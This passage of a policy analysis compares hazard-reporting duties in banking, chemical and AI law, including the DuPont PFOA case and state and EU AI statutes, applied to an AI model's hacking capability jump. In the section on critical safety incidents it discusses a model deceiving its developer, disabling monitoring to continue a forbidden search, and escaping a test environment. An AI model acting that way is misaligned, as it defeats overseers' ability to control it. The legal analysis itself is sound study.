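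Regulators said in July 2026 that they would limit how much highly sensitive information they send and store, partly by reviewing it at the bank (Sanneh, 2026, *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*). An official could reduce the danger of holding a developer's list of unrepaired flaws in the same way, by reading it on the developer's premises and keeping only a dated summary.

The legal powers behind bank supervision became narrower in 2026. *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026), published in American Banker on 27 August, reports that the two agencies told examiners to focus on material financial risks and limited how far back they could look. This focus makes sense because examiners have limited time and should concentrate on what could cause a bank to fail. But Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports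 that Senator Warren asked regulators to scrap policies that made it harder to criticise banks, warning that the policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI risks.

Shah proposes keeping records of AI briefings under the existing legal protection for examination documents. Regulators would describe in advance what kind of evidence warrants a meeting, such as a credible technical assessment that a model is far better than earlier ones at finding or exploiting flaws. They would also specify who must attend, and would give each organisation a written summary within a set period. Each organisation would send the summary to its board's risk committee and document its response. Regulators could do this through guidance, without writing a new rule or publishing anything.

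This would improve the record of a meeting like the one on 7 April but would do little for a small bank. Only systemically important financial institutions and major energy and healthcare organisations would have to be invited. Millbrook Community Bank would be left out unless regulators also sent the summary to banks that had not attended.

### Applying the financial rules to Mythos Preview

None of these rules required a bank to report what Claude Mythos Preview could do. Anthropic's tests had not harmed any bank's systems, so banks had no notification incident to report and nothing to disclose under Item 1.05. In Europe, DORA lets a financial firm voluntarily notify its regulator of a significant cyber threat before an incident occurs. A European bank that read Anthropic's announcement could have done this, but the regulator would have learned little that was not already public.

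Under the American rule, Anthropic itself had a duty to give notice only if it was a bank service provider, meaning a supplier whose services fall under the Bank Service Company Act. Morrison Foerster's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Long-Awaited Computer Security Incident Notice Rules* lists data processing, internet banking and mobile banking among these services. A developer whose model processes a bank's transactions or answers customers through the bank's app might well qualify. Anthropic's case is less clear, because letting JPMorgan Chase use Mythos Preview to search its own software for flaws is closer to supplying a security tool.

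Even if Anthropic did qualify, Mythos Preview's abilities would not have triggered the duty. A supplier has to warn banks only when harm to its service disrupts that service for four hours or more, and the model was working well. The unauthorised users who got into the model in April arguably harmed the security of Anthropic's systems, but Anthropic would have had to notify banks only if the intrusion had also disrupted a covered service for at least four hours.

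The duty better fits what happened in June, when Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for 18 days after the government restricted them. A bank using either model for a covered service would have lost that service for far longer than four hours. A lawyer could argue that a deliberate shutdown is not a computer-security incident, but the agencies wrote that their definition includes incidents "from whatever cause". A bank might therefore have had a stronger claim to be told that a model was unavailable than to be told that the model could break into the bank's systems.

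In April 2026, these rules would not have required anyone to notify Millbrook Community Bank. The bank could have read Anthropic's announcement and installed patches as they arrived. Its first compulsory warning would have come from Larch Cloud, after an attacker had broken into Larch's servers and the engineers had concluded that the outage would be long.

The bank's regulator could have warned it much sooner. The agencies already supervised thousands of banks, had staff who dealt with them regularly, and had recognised in 2021 that they could alert other banks to a threat and recommend defences. They could have sent every bank a one-page confidential letter that week without writing a new rule. But the 2021 rule allows regulators to pass on a warning without requiring them to.

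## Chemical laws that require companies to report hazards they discover

The cyber and financial rules would not entitle Millbrook Water or Millbrook Community Bank to a warning until somebody had broken into a computer. By contrast, American chemical manufacturers have been required since 1977 to tell the government when they learn that one of their products may seriously injure people, even if nobody has fallen ill.

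### The duty to report a substantial risk

Section 8(e) of the U.S. Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 applies to anyone who makes, processes or distributes a chemical and "obtains information which reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. That person must "immediately inform" the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), unless they know that the agency already has the information.

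In guidance from 2003, EPA interprets "immediately" as within 30 calendar days. It had previously expected reports within 15 working days, but companies asked for more time. A company must still telephone at once about an emergency such as a dangerous spill. EPA's *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)* explains that the guidance is not binding, although the duty to report is.

A risk is substantial if the effect is serious enough, and likely enough, to cause considerable concern. The company is not allowed to weigh the chemical's economic benefits against the risk. For cancer, birth defects and other very serious effects, the EPA presumes that people are exposed if the chemical is on the market.

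For acute poisoning, the agency suggests limits based on the dose that kills half the animals in a test. If that oral dose is below 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the company should report the result regardless of how much contact people have with the chemical. Between 50 and 500 milligrams, the decision depends on the amount of contact. Above 500, the company need not report the result. The experts who complained in 2024 that definitions of dangerous AI capabilities were too vague had no comparable scale.

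Managers also have less room to delay the reporting deadline than under the American banking rule, where the deadline runs from when the bank determines that an incident has occurred. A chemical company has "obtained" information as soon as any employee capable of appreciating its significance has it, so a toxicologist's knowledge counts even if the directors have never discussed it. Preliminary results can be reportable, and the company should not wait for conclusive proof.

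Those employees also have a personal duty to report. A company can relieve them of it by setting up an internal procedure that tells staff what to submit, whom to submit it to, and what the federal penalties are for failing to report. The company must also tell the employee in writing whether it passed the information to the EPA. If it did not, it must inform the employee of their right, which the Act protects, to go to the agency directly. The officers in charge of reporting remain personally liable.

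The duty has gaps. When an independent laboratory tests a chemical for its manufacturer, only the manufacturer has to report the findings. A company also does not have to look for hazards, so one that runs few tests may have little to report, although negligence or deliberately avoiding information is no excuse.

### Notices before a new chemical or a new use

A separate part of the Act requires a company to notify the EPA at least 90 days before it starts to manufacture a new chemical, so that the agency can act before the chemical reaches the market. The notice must include what the company knows about the chemical's effects on health and the environment. If the EPA finds an unreasonable risk, it must restrict the chemical. If it has too little information to judge, it must issue an order that limits or prohibits the chemical as far as necessary to protect people. If it finds that an unreasonable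 risk is unlikely, the company can start manufacturing at once.

Companies must also give the EPA 90 days' notice before putting an existing chemical to a "significant new use", but only if the agency has already identified that use in a rule. The agency considers whether the use would expose people in a different way, or to more of the chemical for longer. For example, a solvent might be safe inside sealed factory equipment but dangerous in a household spray. The EPA could write a rule covering sprays that contain the solvent, and companies would then have to notify the agency before selling them.

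The EPA must announce each of these notices within five working days of receiving it, normally giving only the general class of the chemical. Neighbours, researchers and other companies can then see that a review has begun, but competitors do not learn the exact formula.

A company can research a new chemical without submitting a new-chemical notice if it makes only small quantities and tells the people doing the work about any health risks it has reason to suspect. This exemption does not cover section 8(e), which under the EPA's guidance applies to chemicals made for product research and development. If a chemist discovers a serious hazard in an unreleased product, the 30-day reporting period may therefore begin long before the company has to submit a new-chemical notice.

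### How knowledge reaches workers and neighbours

Suppliers warn the people who handle a chemical through its safety data sheet, a standard 16-section document sent to business customers. A report to the EPA does not by itself give that warning. The sheet describes the chemical's hazards, the protective equipment needed, and what to do about a fire or spill. Under the US Hazard Communication Standard, a manufacturer that learns of a significant new hazard must update the sheet within three months. The manufacturer sends the new version with the next shipment, so a customer who bought a large stock and does not reorder may keep using the old one.

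REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, requires suppliers to update a chemical's safety data sheet without delay when new information about a hazard becomes available. They must send the updated sheet to everyone who received the chemical in the previous 12 months. Companies that have registered a chemical with the EU must also update their registration when they learn of new risks, and customers who discover a hazard must tell their supplier.

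People who live near a chemical plant would not receive a data sheet, because they are not its customers. American law did not provide for them until after two accidents at plants run by Union Carbide. In December 1984 a cloud of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas used to make pesticides, escaped from a plant in Bhopal, India. Wolf (1996), in *Fear and Loathing about the Public Right to Know*, puts the toll at more than 2,500 dead and over 200,000 injured. EPA's *More on EPCRA* adds that thousands more later died from their exposure.

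In August 1985 the company's plant at Institute, West Virginia, released another pesticide ingredient. Wolf reports that more than 150 people needed medical attention, while EPA's *25 Years of EPCRA* counts 100 people hospitalised, though the figures may measure different things. The accident made it hard to treat Bhopal as a foreign problem, and Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act the following year.

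The Act requires a facility to notify state and local planning bodies within 60 days when its stock of a listed, extremely hazardous substance first exceeds a set quantity, according to the U.S. Code. These bodies plan for possible accidents. Facilities also send them and the local fire department a yearly inventory of hazardous chemicals, so firefighters can find out what is inside a burning warehouse before going in. If a listed substance escapes in sufficient quantity, the facility must notify the planning bodies immediately.

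One provision directly benefits infrastructure owners. The state commission that receives a release notice must promptly forward it to the state's drinking water agency, which must forward it to any community water system whose source water is affected, according to a summary by PolicyRisk, a website that explains US laws. If the state has no such agency, the commission contacts the water systems itself. A spill upstream of Millbrook would create a duty to warn Millbrook Water. In the AI example, CISA told the Environmental Protection Agency about Tarn's model, but nobody was responsible for telling the waterworks.

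The EU's Seveso III directive, named after an Italian town contaminated by a chemical accident in 1976, requires operators to tell the authorities what dangerous substances they hold. Those with the largest quantities must also write a safety report. People who could be affected by an accident at one of these larger sites, including those in schools and hospitals, must regularly receive instructions on what to do, without having to ask. These instructions resemble the warning that rural hospitals needed in April 2026, because they help people prepare without having to understand the chemistry.

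### What DuPont knew about PFOA

A duty to report hazards relies on the company that discovers them to be honest and use good judgement. When nobody else has the evidence, a hazard can go unreported, as EPA's case against the chemical company DuPont shows.

Starting in 1951, DuPont used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon-related products at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. In March 1981, it learned of a 3M study in which PFOA had killed some newborn rats and caused eye and face defects in others, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Says DuPont Withheld Chemical’s Danger*. Within two months, DuPont found that two of five babies born to exposed employees had similar defects. Blood tests that year showed that PFOA had passed from at least one pregnant worker to her fetus.

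The company then found PFOA in the tap water of nearby homes. It knew by 1987 that the level exceeded its own safety guideline of one part per billion, and confirmed this in 1988 and 1991. It did not report the blood or water results to the EPA.

The agency had at least two opportunities to obtain the blood results. In 1991 it invited companies to search their files for unreported studies and settle past violations on favourable terms. DuPont took part and settled in 1996 without submitting the 1981 results. In May 1997 the EPA asked for "known toxicological information" about PFOA under the plant's hazardous waste permit. DuPont answered a month later and again left out the 1981 results.

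The EPA learned about both sets of results on 6 March 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained DuPont's documents while suing the company over contaminated drinking water. The table, based on a settlement memo from EPA (2013), shows how the agency received the evidence.

| Evidence | When DuPont had it | When the EPA received it | Who sent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFOA passing from mother to fetus | June 1981 at the latest | March 2001 | Bilott |
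| Tap water above DuPont's guideline | By 1987 | March 2001 | Bilott |
| Three studies of rats inhaling related chemicals | July and August 1997 | December 2004 | DuPont |
| Blood tests of twelve residents | By 5 August 2004 | 15 September 2004 | Bilott |
| Blood tests of ten other residents | 2004 at the latest | 20 December 2004 | DuPont |

The EPA filed its first complaint in July 2004, more than three years after Bilott's letter. Within weeks, DuPont received the twelve residents' blood tests, but it still missed the 30-day deadline for reporting them by ten days, according to the agency. The tests, which Bilott sent to the EPA, showed between 15.7 and 128 parts per billion of PFOA, compared with an average of about 5 in the general population.

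DuPont denied that it had broken the law. In a 2003 letter to the EPA, *TSCA Section 8(e) PFOA Reporting Requirements*, it called the claims about the 1981 results and the water tests unfounded, and described the blood data as a one-page list covering eight employees. It later argued that the human results only confirmed similar findings in animals that it had already reported, and did not prove a substantial risk. But the Environmental Working Group, a campaign group, argued in its *TSCA 8(e) Petition to US EPA* that finding an industrial chemical in umbilical cord blood was reportable in itself, and all the more so because DuPont already knew that PFOA was toxic.

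The campaigners had the better argument. Eight employees are too few to prove that PFOA causes birth defects, but the law does not require proof. The EPA had no other human data showing that PFOA passed from mother to fetus, so the results were new information. DuPont's defence shows how a company can persuade itself that an alarming result is not alarming enough to report. An AI developer could reason the same way about a model that succeeded in only a few test runs.

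### The penalty and what it achieved

DuPont settled in December 2005 without admitting liability, as the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data* reported. It agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects, including research into whether its products broke down into PFOA. EPA (2005) said the penalty was the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained. Seven of the eight alleged violations concerned section 8(e).

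DuPont's penalty was small compared with the maximum the law allowed. The EPA could seek up to $25,000 for each day of violation before 30 January 1997 and $27,500 for each day after that. From 15 June 1981 to 6 March 2001, this came to $183.8 million for the mother-to-fetus results alone. DuPont paid less than 6% of that to settle all eight counts, or about $1,400 for each day it withheld those results.

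The EPA accepted so much less because it feared losing in court. If a judge had decided that DuPont's silence had not directly disrupted the agency's work, the maximum under the EPA's penalty policy would have fallen by a factor of 30, to $6.1 million. A five-year time limit on penalties might have reduced the maximum to $16.6 million. If DuPont had won both arguments, the penalty for that count would have been only about $550,000. The time limit is a particular problem for reporting duties, because the longer a company hides a hazard, the more of its silence may go unpunished.

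The EPA had also weakened its own case. Its 1991 compliance programme produced so many notices, waivers and amendments that the judge had "great difficulty making sense" of the agreement with DuPont. The EPA may have given up its right to penalise the company over the water results.

The agency believed the case would deter others and wrote that companies had submitted significantly more information since the first complaint. It gave no figures, and some of the additional reports may have covered trivial findings. DuPont settled another penalty case under the Act in 2010, according to the docket in EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company* (2010). The filings include a list of studies that DuPont had designated as section 8(e) reports.

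It is hard to know how much sooner residents would have had clean water if DuPont had reported in 1981. The EPA could have begun studying PFOA 20 years earlier, but officials might have been slow to see the danger. A 2002 agreement required DuPont to provide alternative water or treatment only where PFOA exceeded 150 parts per billion, 150 times the company's own guideline. EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company and The Chemours Company PFOA Settlements* records that later orders reduced this to 0.5 in 2006, 0.4 in 2009 and 0.07 in 2017. Early notice would have given the agency more time to reach a better threshold, but officials would still have had to work out what it should be.

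The duty failed to produce the information for almost two decades. Bilott found the documents through a private lawsuit, which the residents could bring only because they already suspected that something was wrong. The duty did make the silence punishable once the documents came out, because the 1981 papers were dated and the EPA could calculate the delay to the day. A reporting duty for AI developers would need another way to get the evidence, such as inspections, protected complaints by employees, or outside testers who must report what they find. Chemical law provides the first two but does not require independent laboratories to report their findings.

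### Trade secrets, security and backlogs

Companies cannot normally keep the health findings in a section 8(e) report secret. The EPA may publish health and safety studies even if the company marks them confidential, except for details of how the chemical is made or the proportions in a mixture. In its 2003 guidance the agency treated the chemical's identity as part of the study, but the public does not always learn it. DuPont claimed that the names of the chemicals in the three rat studies were confidential, and the EPA's public memo leaves them out, so readers who learn that the studies revealed a substantial risk cannot tell which products to avoid.

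The community right-to-know law handles trade secrets more carefully. A facility can withhold a chemical's specific name if it justifies this to the EPA, but it must still disclose the chemical's general class and give the name to a doctor who needs it to treat a patient. An AI law could likewise let a developer keep its methods from competitors while requiring it to tell a utility's security team what they need to know to protect its pumps.

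Information about dangerous chemicals can also help terrorists choose a target. In 1999 Congress restricted access to chemical plants' worst-case accident scenarios, which estimate how many people a release could harm. Members of the public can read the scenarios in federal reading rooms but cannot take copies. This inconveniences worried neighbours, but it is a sensible compromise because it makes compiling a national list harder for an attacker. Officials could let infrastructure owners inspect details of unrepaired software flaws in a similar way.

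Another programme, meant to protect the plants themselves, required facilities that held certain dangerous chemicals to report them to CISA. The highest-risk sites also had to assess their weaknesses and carry out a security plan. Congress let the programme's authority expire on 28 July 2023 and had not renewed it two years later. CISA could still offer advice, but it could no longer require reports, inspect the sites or check workers' names against the terrorist watchlist. A reporting duty for AI models could lapse in the same way if lawmakers gave it an expiry date and then failed to extend it.

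Officials may also receive information faster than they can use it. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that the EPA had typically met its 90-day deadline for reviewing new chemicals less than 10% of the time between 2017 and 2022. Until Congress amended the Act in 2016, a company could start production if the review period ended without agency action, which let unexamined chemicals onto the market. Companies must now wait for a decision even if it is late, which can keep safer substitutes off the market. The EPA has to refund a company's fee if it misses the deadline, but the refund does little for a manufacturer whose factory is idle.

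Regulators can also be slow to pass warnings on to the public. The EPA stopped routinely posting new section 8(e) reports online in 2019, citing a lack of resources, and resumed in 2022. In the meantime, companies could fulfil their legal duty to report while workers and neighbours had no easy way to read the reports.

The basic deadlines have not changed since then, but the EPA has had difficulty with a newer duty. Companies that have made or imported PFAS, the family of long-lasting chemicals that includes PFOA, since 2011 must report what they know about the chemicals. In May 2025 the agency postponed the start of reporting from July 2025 to April 2026, partly because it needed more time to test its software. That November it proposed to exempt some companies, including importers of finished goods containing PFAS.

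Enforcement of the new-chemical rules continued but was slow. On 5 May 2025 the EPA's appeals board approved a settlement with Cytonix, which had developed a substitute for a long-chain fluorinated chemical. Inspectors had discovered the possible violations in 2022, according to National Law Review's *EAB Issues Consent Agreement and Final Order for TSCA Section 5 Violations* (2025). Unlike in the DuPont case, government inspectors found the problem themselves. An inspector can more easily notice that a company is making an unregistered chemical than discover a test result in its files.

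### A substantial-risk report for Claude Mythos Preview

If section 8(e) had covered AI models in April 2026, Anthropic would have had to report Mythos Preview's hacking skills. The tests reasonably supported the conclusion that the model could cause serious harm, and the duty would have applied whether or not an attack had occurred or Anthropic had decided to release the model.

The EPA asks only that a notice include the name and contact details of the person reporting, the chemical's identity, a summary of the risk, and the source of the information with any supporting data. It estimates that a first report takes an average of 27 hours to prepare. In a similar notice, Anthropic could have named the model version and compared its results on the Firefox and open-source tests with those of Claude Opus 4.6. It could also have described how it ran the tests without naming any unrepaired flaws.

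The chemical trigger suits a capability jump well, but the 30-day deadline suits hazards that develop over years and would have been too long in this case. If an engineer had understood the danger on 24 February, when staff began using the model widely, the report would have been due on 26 March, the day Fortune revealed the leak. If nobody had understood it until 26 March, the deadline would have been 25 April, 18 days after the public announcement. Anthropic briefed officials by 29 March without any such duty.

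The trigger would have made more difference at Tarn Labs. The reporting deadline would have run from the testers' result that Monday in March, because they could appreciate what it meant, rather than from the second team's confirmation or the release decision in May. The government would have had a written report by the end of April at the latest. If Tarn had adopted the EPA's recommended procedure, it would also have told each tester who raised the result, in writing, whether it had reported it.

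A data sheet would serve a different reader, someone who has to take precautions. The table adapts some of a data sheet's usual contents to an AI model.

| Part of the sheet | For a chemical | For a model such as Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, supplier and emergency telephone number | Version, developer and emergency contact |
| Hazards | Poisoning, fire, corrosion | Kinds of systems it can break into, and how reliably |
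| Evidence | Species, doses and results | Number of runs, tools allowed, cost and comparison with the previous model |
| Handling and storage | Containers and ventilation | Who may use the model and how the developer secures it |
| Accidental release | How to contain a spill | How to revoke access, and whom to call if somebody steals the model |
| Protection | Gloves, masks | Which equipment to disconnect or patch first |

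Anthropic's system card and the technical account by Carlini and colleagues already contained much of the information for the hazard and evidence rows. A small waterworks would have needed the last row most. The waterworks would also need a new sheet after each important change, because fine-tuning or better tools can give an existing model new abilities, while the toxicity of a pure chemical stays the same.

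The hardest part is deciding who should receive the sheet. A chemical supplier knows its customers, and a plant's operator knows who lives nearby. Local planning committees work because a gas cloud travels only a limited distance. But someone anywhere in the world could use Anthropic's or Tarn's models over the internet to attack Millbrook Water, even if it is a customer of neither company. A warning about a model would therefore have to go to whole sectors, through bodies such as WaterISAC.

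Reports about a chemical also tend to be useful no matter which company makes it. Once the EPA knows that PFOA passes from mother to fetus, it can apply that finding to every manufacturer's PFOA. A report on Mythos Preview describes only one model, though it gives officials a strong reason to expect similar abilities in others soon. Restricting Mythos Preview would not protect Millbrook from a competitor's model.

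The advance notices would work less well for AI. A rule on significant new uses works only if officials can identify the use beforehand, but Anthropic had not set out to give Mythos Preview its hacking skills. A 90-day notice before release would have caught those skills if Anthropic had tested for them in time, but it might also have kept the model from the Glasswing partners who used it to find and repair flaws. Delaying a toxic chemical usually reduces people's exposure to it, but delaying a model that both attackers and defenders could use may leave defenders less time to fix flaws before a rival's model appears.

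## AI laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had laws requiring developers of the most advanced AI models to report to a government. These laws put the duty on the company, which is usually the first to learn of a capability jump. But the states mainly require reports of incidents that have hurt people, and the EU requires a notice once a developer has used a certain amount of computing power, whatever the resulting model can do.

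### Who the state laws cover and when they start

California's governor approved SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. That was 11 days before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. He said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", the Springfield Business Journal reported. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so only California's was in force in early December 2026.

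New York is preparing to enforce its RAISE Act. The state opened a registration portal for large developers on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later the attorney general, Letitia James, announced an AI enforcement unit, as reported in EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A proposed second version of the Act would require independent audits and give regulators more authority to examine how companies develop models, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

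All three laws cover the same companies. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but under these provisions the attorney general can fine only large ones for failing to report.

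### Whether a capability jump is a critical safety incident

The three states define a critical safety incident in almost identical words. The California Legislature listed four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), alters them or steals them, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
2. There is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
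3. The developer loses control of a model, "causing death or bodily injury".
4. A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A capability jump that causes no harm cannot meet any of the first three descriptions. The fourth requires deception but not injury. A model that finds thousands of software flaws at its testers' request has not deceived anyone. If the same model switched off its developer's monitoring to continue a forbidden search, its hacking skill would help to show that the risk had increased, but the developer would have to report because of the deception. A weaker model that deceived its developer might therefore meet the description more readily than a very capable one that followed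 instructions.

A lawyer arguing for a broader reading could cite the California legislature's findings, which mention emerging capabilities, and its instruction that courts construe the Act "liberally" to achieve its purposes. That instruction could help with an ambiguous word, but it probably could not make "harm" mean "ability to cause harm", especially since the legislature defined catastrophic risk separately and made its "materialization" the trigger.

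The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. It covers only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

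This list does not include expert help for a human hacker. If a criminal directed a model step by step through a hospital's network and 60 patients died, the developer could argue that the attack was not a catastrophic risk under the Act because a human supervised it. Legislators may have wanted to avoid a great many reports of ordinary crimes committed with AI tools. Mythos Preview could meet the definition because it could find and exploit flaws overnight without help. But a risk that meets the definition must still cause harm before the developer has to report an incident.

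In the invented case of Tarn Labs and Millbrook Water, Tarn's test result in March would not be an incident. The attack in July might not be one either, because shutting down the town's pumps would count only if it killed or seriously hurt more than 50 people or caused more than $1 billion in damage. Even then, the company whose model the intruder used would have to report it, not Tarn.

### Deadlines, recipients and penalties

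The table compares the rules for incident reports in the California statute, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
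| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that it occurred, or learning enough to believe so reasonably | Learning enough to believe reasonably that it occurred |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
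| First yearly report on incidents | Due in 2027 | Due in 2028 | Due by January 2029 |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This could produce a quick warning after an attack has begun, but the duty applies only if there has been a critical safety incident.

Illinois has the clearest starting point for the deadline because a developer cannot delay it by taking longer to decide, as a bank can under the 36-hour rule. New York has two starting points joined by "or", so a developer could argue that it may wait for the later one. A court might reject that argument because it would make the words about reasonable belief pointless.

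The fines are small, since a million dollars is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company that counts as a large developer. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, so an infrastructure owner harmed by a late report could not collect them. A developer may well care more about the potential embarrassment of a public lawsuit than about the money.

Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Auditors must check compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks, release documents and internal-use summaries. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so auditors may not be explicitly required to look for incidents that a developer failed to report. An auditor who examines how the developer identifies and responds to incidents could still find one.

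Each state can let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of its own if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. The White House Accord of September 2026 would not qualify, because it does not require incident reporting.

### California's confidential summaries of internal risk

The summaries that large developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services come closer to covering a capability jump, because they are required even if no harm has occurred. They describe the catastrophic risks that a developer has found in its own "internal use" of frontier models. They are normally due every three months, but a developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing.

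Developers often use a model internally before they release it, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, points out that most of the OpenAI agents behind July's intrusion into Hugging Face were running an unreleased research model. A summary of the risks from internal use could therefore give officials information that would not appear in a public document for months.

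But the words "internal use" limit what a developer has to include. Anthropic's 24-hour review in February might belong in a summary, because it concerned the company's own infrastructure. Anthropic could probably have complied fully without describing the danger that a criminal might later use the model against a waterworks, because that danger comes from release or theft. An official who read that the model might break out of its test environment could still infer that it was good at breaking into computer systems.

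The schedule also makes the summary a slow way to warn officials. If Anthropic had filed one on 23 February, the day before staff began using Mythos Preview widely, the next would have been due on 23 May, 46 days after the public announcement. If it had counted three months from when the law took effect in January, a summary would have been due around the beginning of April. The developer chooses the schedule, so officials cannot rely on receiving a summary by the earlier date.

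The California Legislature required the office to restrict the internal-use summaries to staff "with a specific need to know the information", and exempted them from public records requests. It also allowed the office and the attorney general to pass incident reports to the governor, the Legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries. The statute doesn't give infrastructure owners a right to see the summaries or require anyone to tell owners what they contain.

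This restriction may even keep some staff from seeing information that others in the same office receive. The state cyber centre, which is part of the Office of Emergency Services, misdated the launch of Mythos Preview in its April bulletin. The office may not have received a useful summary by then, the staff who wrote the bulletin may not have seen it, or they may have left its contents out because the bulletin was public. The first two explanations fit the mistaken date better.

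Protecting these documents makes sense because a summary might describe how a model got past its developer's controls, which would interest competitors and thieves. But officials could write a separate warning without those details, as the water sector's centre did in April using only public material. California's law doesn't forbid such a warning, but it doesn't assign anyone to write it.

New York will require similar summaries but allow wider sharing. The summaries will be due every three months unless the state's office agrees to another schedule. The office may send both summaries and incident reports to "other governmental entities", which could arguably include a city-owned waterworks, but not a private hospital or a community bank. Narayan proposes sharing the reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use, which would not need new legislation.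 More officials would then have the information, but getting it to the owners of waterworks, hospitals and banks would take a further step. Illinois follows California more closely, since its provision on sharing reports covers incidents and does not mention the summaries.

### Publication at release and disclosure by employees

Infrastructure owners can read one document that California requires, a summary of a large developer's catastrophic risk assessments and their results. The developer must publish it before or when it deploys a new frontier model, and may do so in a system card. The developer may leave out trade secrets and details that could endanger security, but must explain what kind of information it has removed.

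The system card for Mythos Preview gave infrastructure owners real information about the model's hacking skills without anyone having suffered an attack, but its timing is less satisfactory. Under the statute, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks when the company announced it on 7 April. If they were using it mainly to find flaws in their own software, that looks like deployment, and the summary may have been due in March. If they were mainly helping Anthropic evaluate the model, the summary was not due until later. They were probably doing both, and the statute has no test for determining the "primary purpose" of such a programme.

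Employees could also reveal a capability jump before any harm occurs. California bars frontier developers from punishing staff who assess safety risks if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee who made the report monthly updates. If managers at Tarn Labs withheld the March result, a tester could report it to the attorney general, who could pass the report to other agencies.

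This protection allows employees to report a danger but doesn't require them to, whereas chemical company employees have a personal duty to report under section 8(e). It works only if someone is willing to risk a career and the danger fits the narrow definition of catastrophic risk. Illinois has similar protection. New York's Act has no section on it.

### The European Union's notice of systemic risk

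The EU's AI Act treats some general-purpose models as having "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities are powerful enough to affect the whole European market. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The developer can dispute this, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. According to *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, the Commission can apparently also designate a model that it has not evaluated.

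Under Article 52 of the Act as adopted in 2024, a developer must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, once a model meets the criteria or the developer learns that it will. Companies plan their computing budgets before they begin training, so this notice may be due months before anyone has tested the finished model. The developer has to show that the model meets the criteria but can do so by stating how much computing power it used, so the notice is not very informative. Tarn Labs might have notified the Commission long before March without either of them knowing anything about pump controllers.

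Article 55 requires developers of these models to test them, reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Act again defines a serious incident by its consequences, which include death, serious damage to health or property, and a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. A laboratory test result would clearly not qualify, and if an attack stopped Millbrook's pumps for a day, the disruption might not count as irreversible.

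The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet these duties. It is voluntary, but the Commission has confirmed that following it is an adequate way to show compliance, and Anthropic has signed it, according to GGI, an alliance of law and accounting firms. In that version, signatories agree to give the AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model by the time they place it on the EU market. The report covers the model's capabilities, the developer's assessment of the risks and its safeguards.

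The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |

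The model report is the closest of these documents to a compulsory, confidential account of what a new model can do. It can describe a dangerous ability that nobody has used, and it goes to officials whose job is to understand it. Its weakness is that the deadline depends on the European market, so a developer that keeps a model inside the company, or offers it only elsewhere, may not yet have to file a report when the model is newest.

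### What European officials received about Mythos

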